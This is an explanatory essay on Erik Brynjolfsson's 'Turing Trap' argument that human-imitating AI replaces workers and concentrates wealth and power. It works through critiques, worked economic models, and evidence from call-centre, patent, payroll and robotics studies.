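# The Turing Trap: Erik Brynjolfsson's argument about AI that replaces workers

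## What is the Turing Trap?

The Turing Trap is a situation in which a few people hold most of the wealth, and then most of the political power, and everyone else has no way to improve their position. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Digital Economy Lab at Stanford University, coined the term. In *The Turing Trap*, an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that AI that imitates people could lead there because it makes workers replaceable, while AI that extends what people can do keeps them indispensable. He thinks engineers, companies and governments all lean too far towards imitation.

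The name refers to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed a test of machine intelligence in 1950. A machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. Turing adapted the test from the imitation game, a parlour game in which men pretended to be women, or women men, and the other players guessed. In *The Turing Trap*, a 2022 Brookings webinar with the economist Anton Korinek, Brynjolfsson recalled that he found the test convincing as a teenager. He has since changed his mind, and now compares a machine that passes it to a magician who levitates a woman on stage. The trick is better evidence that the audience is gullible than that the magician has overcome gravity. His bigger complaint is economic. He argues that the test gave researchers the goal of building a machine that could stand in for a person.

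### The terms

Brynjolfsson writes about human-like AI (HLAI), meaning AI that reproduces abilities people already have. He avoids the term "human-level" because it suggests a single scale with people at the top. A 1970s pocket calculator multiplies better than any person, and a chimpanzee has a better short-term memory, but both are far less capable than people in most other ways.

Automation means using a machine to do a task that a person did, such as selling tickets at a railway station. Augmentation means using a machine to let people do more, or do new things. Brynjolfsson's example is the bulldozer, because an employer will pay far more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Economists make the same distinction by calling a machine a substitute for labour if it lowers the value of a worker's contribution, and a complement if it raises that value.

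His other example of augmentation, the jet engine, is less simple. Jets let a pilot carry many more passengers much farther in an hour, so an airline with a fixed number of passengers would have needed fewer pilots. The number of pilots grew because travellers responded by flying so much more. Whether a machine complements workers therefore depends partly on how customers respond, as well as on the machine's design.

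Labour productivity is value added divided by hours worked. Automation and augmentation both raise it, so a rise in productivity doesn't show which one is happening. If the hours needed for a given output shrink towards zero, productivity rises towards infinity, but people are not necessarily richer. Brynjolfsson points out in a note that output could even fall if hours dropped faster than productivity rose. For example, if productivity doubled and hours fell to a third, output would fall to two thirds of its previous level. He thinks this is unlikely in practice and worries mainly about who gets the output.

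The distinction between automation and augmentation is clear enough to state the argument, but Brynjolfsson admits that the line is blurry. A tractor replaces people who worked the field by hand and also creates a job for a driver. Korinek pressed him on this at Brookings, arguing that when a product takes several steps to make, automating some of them makes labour in the others more valuable, but automating the last remaining step leaves nothing for labour to do. Augmentation might then be just an early stage of automation, and if human abilities are finite, the trap may be unavoidable in the long run. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction vague and under-tested. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that automating a scarce skill can open better work to many people who lack it.

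### The argument, link by link

Brynjolfsson's reasoning runs as a chain, and its links are of different kinds:

1. Engineers build AI that imitates human abilities, and firms use it in place of workers. This is a forecast, about what the technology will manage and what managers will do with it.
2. Once a machine can do a task, an extra worker adds less, and wages fall. This is economics.
3. The gains go to the people who own, invent and design the machines. This is economics too.
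4. Concentrated wealth brings concentrated political power. This is a claim about politics.
5. People whom production no longer needs cannot reverse the outcome, because they have nothing to withhold. This is politics again, and also a forecast, since no country has yet automated its way into such a position.

Brynjolfsson is cautious about the middle links in the chain, saying that automation "tends" to lower the value of workers' contributions and that economic power "often" brings political power. The last link makes the situation a trap. He accepts that a fully automated economy could in principle share its output with everybody, but the recipients would depend on the decisions of whoever controlled the machines, and they could not go on strike. Part of his reasoning is that a company can own what a machine knows, whereas nobody can buy the knowledge in a worker's head outright. So a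 universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might deal with falling wages but leave the problem of power unsolved. He told Korinek that he hoped the powerful would be generous, but that history gives no assurance of it.

Brynjolfsson cites free trade as a precedent. Economists had long argued that trade makes countries richer overall while hurting some workers and regions, and they proposed a bargain in which countries would open their borders first and then compensate the losers out of the gains. In his account, the winners grew more powerful and reneged on the compensation. Many workers ended up worse off, and their anger fed a populist backlash that brought in tariffs.

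The story is good evidence that a promise to share the gains later can fail. It is weaker evidence for the fifth link, because the people who lost from trade could still vote. Their backlash changed national policy, though the tariffs may not have made them better off. The majority in the Turing Trap would not have the power to change policy.

### The claim that imitation creates less

Apart from his concern about inequality, Brynjolfsson objects to imitation because he thinks automating existing work creates less wealth than augmenting people does.

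Brynjolfsson asks the reader to imagine that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had built machines 3,500 years ago that did every job in ancient Greece. The machines herd sheep, make pots, weave tunics and mend carts. They also burn incense and chant over the sick. Labour productivity soars and the Greeks live at leisure. But they still die of the same diseases as before, because nobody has invented modern medicine, and free pots and tunics improve their lives only up to a point. He argues that most of the value economies have added since then came from things that did not exist in ancient times.

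The story partly assumes its conclusion, because Brynjolfsson keeps the list of jobs fixed after the machines arrive. The Greeks could also invent things, so an AI that truly reproduced human abilities could invent things as well as weave. The story still supports a narrower, useful point. The gains from making existing goods cheaper are limited, and a society that only ever uses machines for existing tasks will reach that limit. In the published essay, Brynjolfsson draws the idea as three nested areas. The smallest contains the tasks that machines could automate, the next contains all the tasks that people can do, and the third, which is much larger, contains all the tasks that people could do with machines. The drawing has no scale, so it illustrates his belief but doesn't measure anything.

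The other thought experiment is about bookshops. If Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had merely put robot cashiers in existing shops, he might have cut costs a bit. Amazon instead rebuilt the whole business of selling books, with a far larger selection, customer reviews and shopping from home at any hour. This is a fair illustration of why redesign can beat replacement, but an odd one of augmenting workers. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* calls the augmentation "alleged" and asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power. Brynjolfsson himself says that Amazon augmented how *customers* find and buy books, which a technology can do without helping former cashiers.

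Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation has mattered far more than automation for most of the past two centuries, and as evidence he says that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820. An endnote supports this with the real wages of building labourers in Great Britain, which rose from 16 times what a person needed for subsistence in 1820 to 167 times in 2000. These figures cover one trade in one country and stop before modern AI. At Brookings he put the rise at about fiftyfold over a couple of hundred years, so the size of the increase is uncertain even if its direction is clear.

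A tenfold rise in wages over two centuries refutes the idea that machines in general make labour worthless. It cannot show that augmentation caused the rise, because automation was also happening throughout that period and wages reflect the combined effect of everything. Brynjolfsson himself warns that the technologies now in development differ from those that mattered in the past.

His second statistic, from the economists David Autor, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, is that 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. So the stock of jobs is not fixed. But the statistic doesn't show whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones, or what the new ones paid. Automation may even have made some of the new occupations possible by freeing workers from older jobs to fill them.

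### Why a market would automate too much

There is an obvious objection to all this. If augmentation were worth more, firms would already be choosing it.

Brynjolfsson answers with the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which is that under certain conditions, market prices lead to an outcome in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. He names two cases in which the theorem does not apply, and AI involves both.

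The first is innovation, which changes the set of things an economy can produce. The theorem takes that set as given, so it does not guarantee that firms will invent the right things. The second is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a decision. A firm that replaces a worker counts the wages it saves but not the effects on the worker's family and town, where, Brynjolfsson writes, lost opportunities often bring alcoholism, crime and opioid abuse. He cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who coined the term "deaths of despair" for the rise in American deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol.

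When the theorem fails, the guarantee is gone, but the market could err in either direction. The externality does indicate a direction, because firms will lay off too many people if they ignore the costs that lay-offs impose on others. Brynjolfsson says less about why innovation should err the same way, and relies there on the habits and incentives of technologists, managers and tax-writers.

A newer paper, *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), makes the market-failure claim more formal. In its model, competing firms automate so much that both workers and the firms' owners end up worse off. Even a planner who gave no weight to workers' welfare would automate less than these firms do. Brynjolfsson doesn't need a result this strong, because his argument works even if only workers and their neighbours lose. The model, which treats all firms as identical and all workers as identical, shows that such a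 race to automate is possible, but nobody has yet used it to measure one.

Brynjolfsson welcomes automation of dangerous, dull or dirty tasks. He writes that there are many of them, and at Brookings he said he would love to see lots of automation of that sort. He told Korinek that he would like technology to advance faster, and that the trouble is skills and institutions that adapt too slowly. But he argues that the economy is tilted towards replacing people, and he wants to correct that.

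### Is it harder to match people than to beat them?

Brynjolfsson also prefers augmentation for a technical reason. Engineers, he argues, often find it easier to build a machine that does something no human can do than one that matches ordinary people at everyday tasks. He is extending the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that computers can fairly easily match adults at checkers but struggle to match a one-year-old's perception and movement. Machines can detect X-rays and scan billions of web pages, but in 2022 they could not comfort a baby or pick the ripest blueberry off a bush.

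Brynjolfsson's evidence at the time was about whole jobs. AI could perhaps read mammograms better than a radiologist, but O*NET, a US database of occupations, listed 26 other tasks for radiologists, such as comforting a worried patient and planning care with other doctors. He had also examined 950 occupations with Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock, and they found that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most occupations but all of the tasks in none. That study describes the machine learning of 2018 and is out of date as of late 2026.

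Robots have improved a lot since then, but unevenly. In July 2026, Parada (2026) reported for Google DeepMind, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, that its new model could control a humanoid robot from feet to fingertips. On request, the robot walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf. She added that speed still needed work and that the team had not yet reached human-level dexterity. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collected the laboratory's success rates, which are what Moravec might have expected. The robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92 percent of attempts, screwed one in in 36 percent, and tied a rubbish bag in 44 percent.

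Less than four months later, Parada (2026) announced the next version in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that the success rate rose from 0 percent with an earlier model to 93 percent for closing a toolbox lid, from 0 to 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, and from 29 to 75 percent for taking down a hanging cup and setting it on a table. The robot still fails one time in four at the cup task, which most people do without thinking.

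The same model has also controlled humanoid robots at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where they sorted loose metal brackets into containers with 96 percent success. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the work as a proof of concept. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose how many trials it ran, how long they took or how fast the line moved. Without those numbers, nobody can compare the robots with the people who normally do the job.

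The best clue to how well AI can do desk work is which tasks customers delegate to it. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) covers use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Among transcripts from the API, the interface through which companies build Claude into their own software, 77 percent showed automation, mostly the delegation of a whole task, and 12 percent showed augmentation. In the ordinary chat product, the split was nearly even. These numbers measure use, not ability, and they are a year old, which is a long time in this field. Still, companies presumably don't keep paying to delegate tasks that AI does badly. Moravec's contrast now fits manual work much better than desk work.

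While ordinary human abilities are hard for machines to match, imitating them is a poor investment and workers are fairly safe. As matching them gets easier, Brynjolfsson loses one of his reasons for thinking imitation unwise, but the danger to workers grows. In 2022 he expected people to stay indispensable for a few decades, and he did not think that losing that position would be the challenge even in 2030. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told him over dinner that machines would do most of what humans can do by 2029. Brynjolfsson guessed it would take somewhat longer, but progress since then has, if anything, moved towards Brockman's date.

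## Does automation hurt workers and augmentation help them?

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) make the main critique of Brynjolfsson's case about wages. They point out that workers differ in skills, so a machine that replaces one person can help another. Automating a scarce, well-paid skill hurts the few people who have it but may open their line of work to the many who don't. They call this a Turing Transformation. They conclude that engineers and governments should worry less about whether a technology automates tasks and more about whose tasks it automates.

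### How automation could raise most people's pay

The argument uses a small model adapted from the economist Daron Acemoglu. A firm needs two tasks in equal amounts, so the task it does less of sets its output: Y = min(y₁, y₂). Anyone can do the second task, but only skilled workers do the first one well. Everyone else is so slow at it that a firm would lose money by hiring them to do both.

A firm could give the first task to skilled workers and the second to generic ones. But splitting the work reduces output, because workers have to coordinate and they miss what they would learn from doing both tasks. If the loss is large enough, firms hire only skilled workers, who do both tasks, and everyone else works for themselves at a lower wage. Once an AI can do the first task, a firm can hire anybody to do the second.

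The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Three workers, one of them skilled, each have two hours of work to sell. Anyone can earn 0.3 an hour outside the industry. Splitting the tasks reduces output by 40 percent, and the AI costs 0.2 per unit of output.

Without AI, the skilled worker spends an hour on each task and produces 1 unit. Their pay falls between 0.6, which they could earn elsewhere, and 1, their entire output. Pairing them with a generic worker would yield 1.2 units from four hours, and those hours would cost at least 1.2 in wages, so the firm would make no profit. The two generic workers therefore stay outside the firm and earn 0.6 each.

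With AI, any worker can spend both hours on the second task. An hour yields 0.6 units after the coordination loss, and paying for the AI leaves 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. This is more than 0.3, so firms want to hire everybody, and each worker can earn up to 0.96. A generic worker's pay rises by as much as 60 percent, while a skilled worker who used to earn the full 1 loses 0.04. Together, the three workers could earn at most 2.2 before and can now earn up to 2.88, even without any new tasks for people to do.

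Two changes to the set-up undo this result. First, suppose the only worker is skilled, as in Acemoglu's version, where everyone has the skill. The AI then cannot open the job to anyone new, and total pay cannot exceed 0.96, whereas it could reach 1 before. A firm would not want an AI that lowers output from 1 to 0.96, but Agrawal and colleagues note that just having the option to install one can weaken skilled workers' position when they negotiate their pay.

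If the AI's seller raises its price from 0.2 to 0.5 in the example with three workers, an hour with AI yields 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, exactly the outside wage. Generic workers then gain nothing, and the seller takes what they would have gained. The paper leaves open whether AI companies will have enough market power to do this. This is a significant gap because Brynjolfsson worries that gains will flow to the owners of the machines.

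The model also holds the price fixed however much the industry produces. In the example, output rises from 1 to 3.6 units, and customers buy all of it at the old price. If the price fell instead, pay would rise by less, or not at all.

### Taxi drivers, doctors and computers

The paper's best-known example is the London taxi. Since 1865, drivers have had to pass the Knowledge, a test on the city's streets, and most study for three to four years first. Satellite navigation on a phone now finds the route for free. In the model, navigation is the first task, which requires a scarce skill, and driving is the second, which requires a common one. Agrawal and colleagues report that taxi drivers' wages have fallen, while in the United States more than ten times as many people drive for Uber as the roughly 200,000 who drove taxis and limousines in 2018.

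This fits the model but is weaker evidence than it seems. A count of Uber drivers includes people who drive only a few hours a week, and the paper does not give their earnings. The paper cites a study of Uber's effect for the fall in taxi pay, so the fall may be due as much to ride-hailing apps as to navigation apps.

Translation software is a better-measured example. It competes with professional translators, but it also let existing eBay sellers sell in Spanish, which raised their exports by 17.5 percent, according to earlier research that Brynjolfsson co-wrote.

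The medical case is a forecast. If AI took over diagnosis, the skill that sets doctors apart, and the rules allowed it, some of the 3 million registered nurses in the United States could do work now done by its 760,000 physicians and surgeons. This has not happened in radiology so far. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised people ten years earlier to stop training as radiologists. US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and there is a shortage of radiologists, partly because the population is ageing. As Brynjolfsson had argued, reading scans is only part of the job.

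Agrawal and colleagues also give examples of augmentation that increased inequality. Personal computers came out of a research tradition that aimed to extend human abilities, and they do many things that no person can do. Yet they widened inequality by making educated workers more productive and displacing people in bookkeeping, clerical work and manufacturing. The internet also mostly benefited people and places that were already near the top.

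These examples are not clear cases of augmentation, because the bookkeepers lost out when a machine did their work, which is automation. The paper acknowledges that many people call computerisation automation, and it takes no firm position on which technologies belong in which category. Computers are therefore weak evidence that augmentation causes inequality, though they are good evidence that one machine can augment some workers and automate the work of others.

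### Is the distinction any use?

The question is difficult partly because "augmentation" has two meanings. An engineer can use it to mean a machine that does something people can't do, while an economist uses it to mean a machine that makes workers more valuable. Augmentation in the economist's sense helps workers almost by definition. The claim that it helps them in the engineer's sense is empirical, and computers and taxis are evidence against it. Brynjolfsson uses the economist's meaning in his bulldozer example and the engineer's when he asks for benchmarks that push AI beyond what people can do.

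At Brookings, Brynjolfsson praised Cresta, a company whose software suggests replies to call-centre staff, as an example of augmentation, because a person still talks to the customer. But Agrawal and colleagues class the same kind of assistant as automation, because it finds the right answer, as a good agent already does. Both agree that the less skilled agents gained most.

Brynjolfsson had conceded much of this before the critique appeared. In an endnote to the essay, Brynjolfsson (2022) writes that the distinction is clear in theory but "can be trickier in practice", and the main text grants that most technologies do some of both. At Brookings he added that a substitute at one level of a system may be a complement at another. He listed six things that decide whether a technology raises or lowers wages:

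- how far it substitutes for labour
- how far it complements labour
- how much more customers buy when the price falls
- what people buy as they get richer
- how workers respond to a change in wages
- how firms redesign their operations

An engineer controls perhaps two of these, so nobody can read the effect on wages off the design of the machine.

Brynjolfsson replies that he does not need to sort technologies one by one. He would rather use broad incentives to correct the economy's overall lean towards substitution than tell anyone which products to build. This is reasonable only if automating and augmenting inventions have different effects on average, because otherwise there is no lean to correct.

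Automation and augmentation do seem to affect workers differently. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) is the published version of the study behind Brynjolfsson's figure of 60 percent new occupations. It compared the text of US utility patents issued from 1920 to 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. It counted a patent as automation if the text resembled the tasks that workers perform, and as augmentation if it resembled the detailed job titles, which indicate what an occupation produces. A patent could be both or neither. For example, a 1976 mail-processing machine counts as automating the work of mail handlers, and a 1999 method of strengthening fingernails counts as augmenting nail technicians. Some classifications are odd, such as a wash-and-wear coat that counts as automating laundry work.

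Autor and colleagues found that employment and total wages grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. Growing occupations might attract inventors, so the researchers also used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and the difference in employment remained. Augmentation, unlike automation, led to new kinds of work. The damage from automation appears to have grown since 1980 while the benefit from augmentation has not, but the researchers warn that their measures are too rough to confirm this.

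This is the strongest support for Brynjolfsson's distinction. In the taxi story, automating a task multiplied the jobs in the same line of work, but on average the study found the opposite. The study measures only effects within the exposed occupation, so it would miss gains elsewhere, such as those of an eBay seller when software does a translator's job. It also partly supports Agrawal and colleagues on inequality, because new work since 1980 has appeared mainly in high-paid professions and secondarily in low-paid services, with little in between.

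### What an AI assistant did in a call centre

Patents up to 2018 are weak evidence about today's AI. The most detailed workplace evidence on newer AI is about an assistant like Cresta's. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents for a large company that sells business software. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could edit or ignore. Agents got access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

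With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30 percent more. Agents with the assistant and two months of experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months. The best agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. Some of the gain seems to have come from learning, because agents who had used the assistant stayed above their old level during outages, when it gave them no suggestions. New agents also became less likely to quit.

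This looks like a small-scale Turing Transformation, because the AI spread the best workers' know-how to everyone else. But the study covers one company's operation, and the researchers had no data on wages or on whom the company later hired. They say firms might respond by hiring more novices, or by looking for AI that replaces them altogether.

### What has happened to jobs since ChatGPT

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied US employment using records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. They updated the results in August 2026. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains between 3.5 and 5 million workers in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do.

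They found no general loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly reduced young people's employment by hiring fewer of them, since departures did not rise.

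Base pay has barely changed for young workers or for workers exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson's essay predicts falling wages, but so far the effect has been on employment instead, possibly because employers find it easier to leave a post unfilled than to cut a salary. The pay data also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in some of these occupations.

The most relevant test for the Turing Trap separates uses of AI that automate work from uses that augment it. It relies on the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches people's queries to Claude with a list of occupational tasks. Claude then classifies the queries as automating, augmenting or neither. The researchers gave each occupation a score for each kind of use and compared the scores with changes in employment.

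Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation, after controlling for complementary use and overall use. The link weakened steadily with age. Complementary use had no clear link with young workers' employment, but was associated with growth about 2 percentage points higher among workers aged 41 to 49. The data therefore fit the claim that automation hurts young workers better than the claim that augmentation helps them. However, the labels describe how people used a chatbot, so a worker who delegates a dull report to Claude and keeps their job still counts towards automation.

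### How far to trust the payroll figures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and they list several reasons for caution.

Education is the biggest other factor that could explain why young people's employment growth differs between occupations more and less exposed to AI. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points, but it falls to 9 when comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates. In another sample of firms, the same comparison cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 could be due to chance. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as schooling lost to the pandemic. Or AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect.

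The trend also began before ChatGPT. Exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic, then fell back to roughly their earlier position by late 2022. They kept falling for more than three years after that, and a return to normal does not explain this later decline.

The pattern is also much weaker in national data. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most on education, health and public administration. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms, so some of the missing jobs may be in small ones.

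Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, calculates that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. It also describes a large Danish study which found that AI had changed how workers spend their time but not yet their employment, hours or earnings. In the United States, Ara Kharazian, Lisa Simon and Ryan Stevens found that firms which adopted AI increased employment by 10 percent over the next two years. That result may partly reflect which firms buy AI early, since growing companies have more money to spend on it.

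These findings conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a large fall among them barely changes the total. Unemployment by occupation is also a poor guide to hiring, because US surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had one aren't counted under any occupation. The timing still makes it hard to blame AI for the whole decline. SIEPR notes that AI models could do very little in 2022, and that two studies found hiring dropped after interest rates rose but before ChatGPT's release.

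### Better novices, fewer of them

AI can help novices most in the call centre even as fewer young people get jobs in exposed occupations, which include customer service. If each novice resolves 30 percent more issues an hour and the number of issues stays the same, the company needs 23 percent fewer novice hours. Hiring grows only if cheaper support leads customers to use a lot more of it, as happened with air travel, where the number of pilots grew. The call-centre study also followed people who already had the job, whereas the job losses in the payroll data come from young people not being hired.

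The technology has also improved since GPT-3, which could suggest replies to a human agent. Many systems in 2026 can handle the conversation themselves. A tool that makes a beginner nearly as good as an expert can already do much of what the beginner was hired to do. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suspect that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what new graduates have, and complements knowledge gained through practice. Their data are consistent with this, but the pattern for textbook knowledge disappears once they control for education.

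That pattern is close to the reverse of a Turing Transformation, in which experts lose their premium and outsiders enter the field. The payroll data do not record whether a worker has a degree, so they could miss some outsiders. But even in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers are graduates, where one might hope to find outsiders, young people's employment has fallen in the most exposed jobs and grown in the least exposed. In these occupations, the split extends to workers as old as 30.

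## Would replacing workers concentrate power?

In Brynjolfsson's argument, a Turing Trap occurs only if people who lose their place in production also lose their say over who gets the proceeds. A fall in hiring, even a lasting one, is not enough. He theorizes that they would lose that say for reasons that have more to do with knowledge than wages.

### Knowledge that nobody could take away

Brynjolfsson argues that for most of history, the knowledge that production depends on was in people's heads. One person can hold only a tiny part of what even a medium-sized business needs to know, so every business had to involve many people. Their knowledge was also inalienable, meaning that nobody could separate it from them. Nobody can learn everything a colleague knows, and the law does not let people sell the contents of their minds outright. An employer who wants a worker's knowledge has to keep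 the worker willing to turn up, so the worker gets a wage and some influence over decisions.

By contrast, a company can own a database or a trained model, copy it, sell it and keep it all in one place. Once the knowledge is in a machine, the company can use it without anyone's consent. Brynjolfsson writes only that the change "enables (though does not demand)" a greater concentration of power.

Brynjolfsson combines two older ideas. In 1945 the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planning board could ever get the information it needed to run an economy. He was responding to Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who held that a board with enough information could do it. Hayek pointed out that much of this information consists of small local facts, such as a lorry about to leave half empty or spare stock that could cover a shortage. The person on the spot knows these things but often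 can't put them into words, so Hayek thought that person should make the decision.

The other idea is incomplete contracts theory, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed in the 1980s and 1990s. No contract can cover every situation, and whoever owns an asset decides what happens to it in the situations left out. Ownership therefore gives people bargaining power. It also gives them a reason to work harder on a business, because nobody can deny them a share of the gains.

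Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018), in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, joined the two ideas in a simple example. A wholesaler and a retailer each choose an effort level, L. Revenue is √(L₁ × L₂), and effort costs each of them ½L². As long as only the retailer knows what local customers want, the two split the revenue equally. Each bears the full cost of their own effort but gets only half the revenue it brings in, so both limit their effort. Each chooses an effort level of ¼, revenue is ¼, and each has 3/32 left after costs.

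Then sensors and predictive software give the wholesaler the retailer's knowledge. The wholesaler can now specify the efficient effort, ½ each, and pay the retailer just enough to compensate for that effort. Revenue doubles, total surplus rises from 3/16 to ¼, and the wholesaler gets the whole surplus.

The retailer in this example still has a job, but she works twice as hard for the same revenue of ⅛, and her surplus is gone. So people can lose their bargaining power without being replaced, if a machine learns what they know. This complicates Brynjolfsson's advice to build AI that augments people. His favourite example of augmentation, the call-centre assistant, spread the best agents' know-how to novices, which helps the novices but makes the best agents easier to do without.

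### The café chain

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives the fullest version of the theory. Zoë Hitzig, an economist at the Harvard Society of Fellows, was also working at OpenAI when she presented the paper. The paper's running example is a café chain with two local managers and a headquarters. The three first agree on who owns the cafés. Then each makes investments that no contract can specify, such as a manager learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds.

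They divide them by a rule called the Shapley value. The three could join the business in six possible orders, and each receives the average of what their arrival adds across those orders. In three of the orders, a given manager joins before headquarters and adds only what her café can earn alone, because the managers can't cooperate without headquarters. In one order, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the other two, she joins last and completes the chain.

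To illustrate the effect of ownership with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose a bit of extra effort by the manager would add $60 when she works with headquarters and one café, but only $12 when she runs the café alone. If she owns the café, the effort earns her half of the $12 and a sixth of the $60, which is $16. (She also gets a third of what the effort adds to the whole chain, whoever owns the cafés.) If headquarters owns the café, she has nothing to run alone, so she loses the $6, keeps the $10, and will put in less effort.

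In this model, a café is worthless without someone who knows its neighbourhood, and only the manager does. If headquarters owns the cafés, its own incentive to invest is therefore no stronger, while the managers' incentive is weaker. Local ownership is better however valuable coordination might be, which is Hayek's conclusion restated as a result about contracts.

Now suppose AI turns the managers' knowledge into something headquarters can own. Headquarters can then hold both cafés and the knowledge to run them, so it can coordinate the two even when it deals with only one manager. Coordination multiplies the value of extra effort by a factor Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call λ, so the manager's $10 becomes $10 × λ. If λ is more than 1.6, that is more than the $16 she would get as an owner.

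In general, write α for the share of a manager's marginal product that she could achieve alone, which is 0.2 here. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always invests more when it owns the cafés and the knowledge. Above this threshold the managers do too, so the chain produces a larger surplus. The threshold depends on how much a manager can achieve alone. If she can achieve nothing, any gain from coordination is enough, but if she can achieve everything, coordination has to more than quadruple the value of her effort. Central ownership can also produce a larger surplus below the threshold if headquarters' investments matter much more than the managers'.

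Headquarters must also be able to use what it knows. By one estimate that the paper cites, people reason consciously at only about 60 bits a second, so a human head office that received every fact about every café would drown in them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to N similar cafés, of which headquarters can handle only K at once. The condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

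With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 12 if headquarters can handle ten cafés, 2.4 if it can handle fifty, and 1.2 if it can handle all 100. AI models can now take in hundreds or thousands of pages at a time, which raises K and might give a chain a very good reason to centralise under an AI, even if it had none under a human head office.

### From cafés to governments

The model identifies which ownership arrangement produces the most within a firm. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any real business, so the model shows the direction of an effect but not its size. Its scenario is also less harsh than the wholesaler example, because the parties choose the owners together at the start, and a manager could demand a good price for her café and her knowledge. Real workers may never get that offer, because a firm that records its sales and customer chats can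 learn much of what its staff know without paying them for it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the call-centre study as a case of AI extracting know-how from transcripts.

The model has no voters or government, so Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw on other people's research to connect its economics to politics. Concentrated industries can lobby more effectively, and US policy seems to follow the wishes of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. Companies whose AI answers people's questions can also influence what the public believes. And if AI makes skills pay less, people may study less, which could weaken democracy because more educated people tend to participate more in politics. These worries are reasonable, but none of them follows from the model's condition λ > 1 + 3α. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that the political danger depends less on centralisation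 than on whether anyone can hold the powerful to account.

### Has control moved to head office?

If the theory is right, firms should get bigger, industries should become more concentrated and local managers should lose their freedom to decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in American shops. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," its co-founder Debbi Fields said. In 1987 Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked.

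Wider figures also show business becoming more concentrated. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the four largest firms in an industry have increased their share by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

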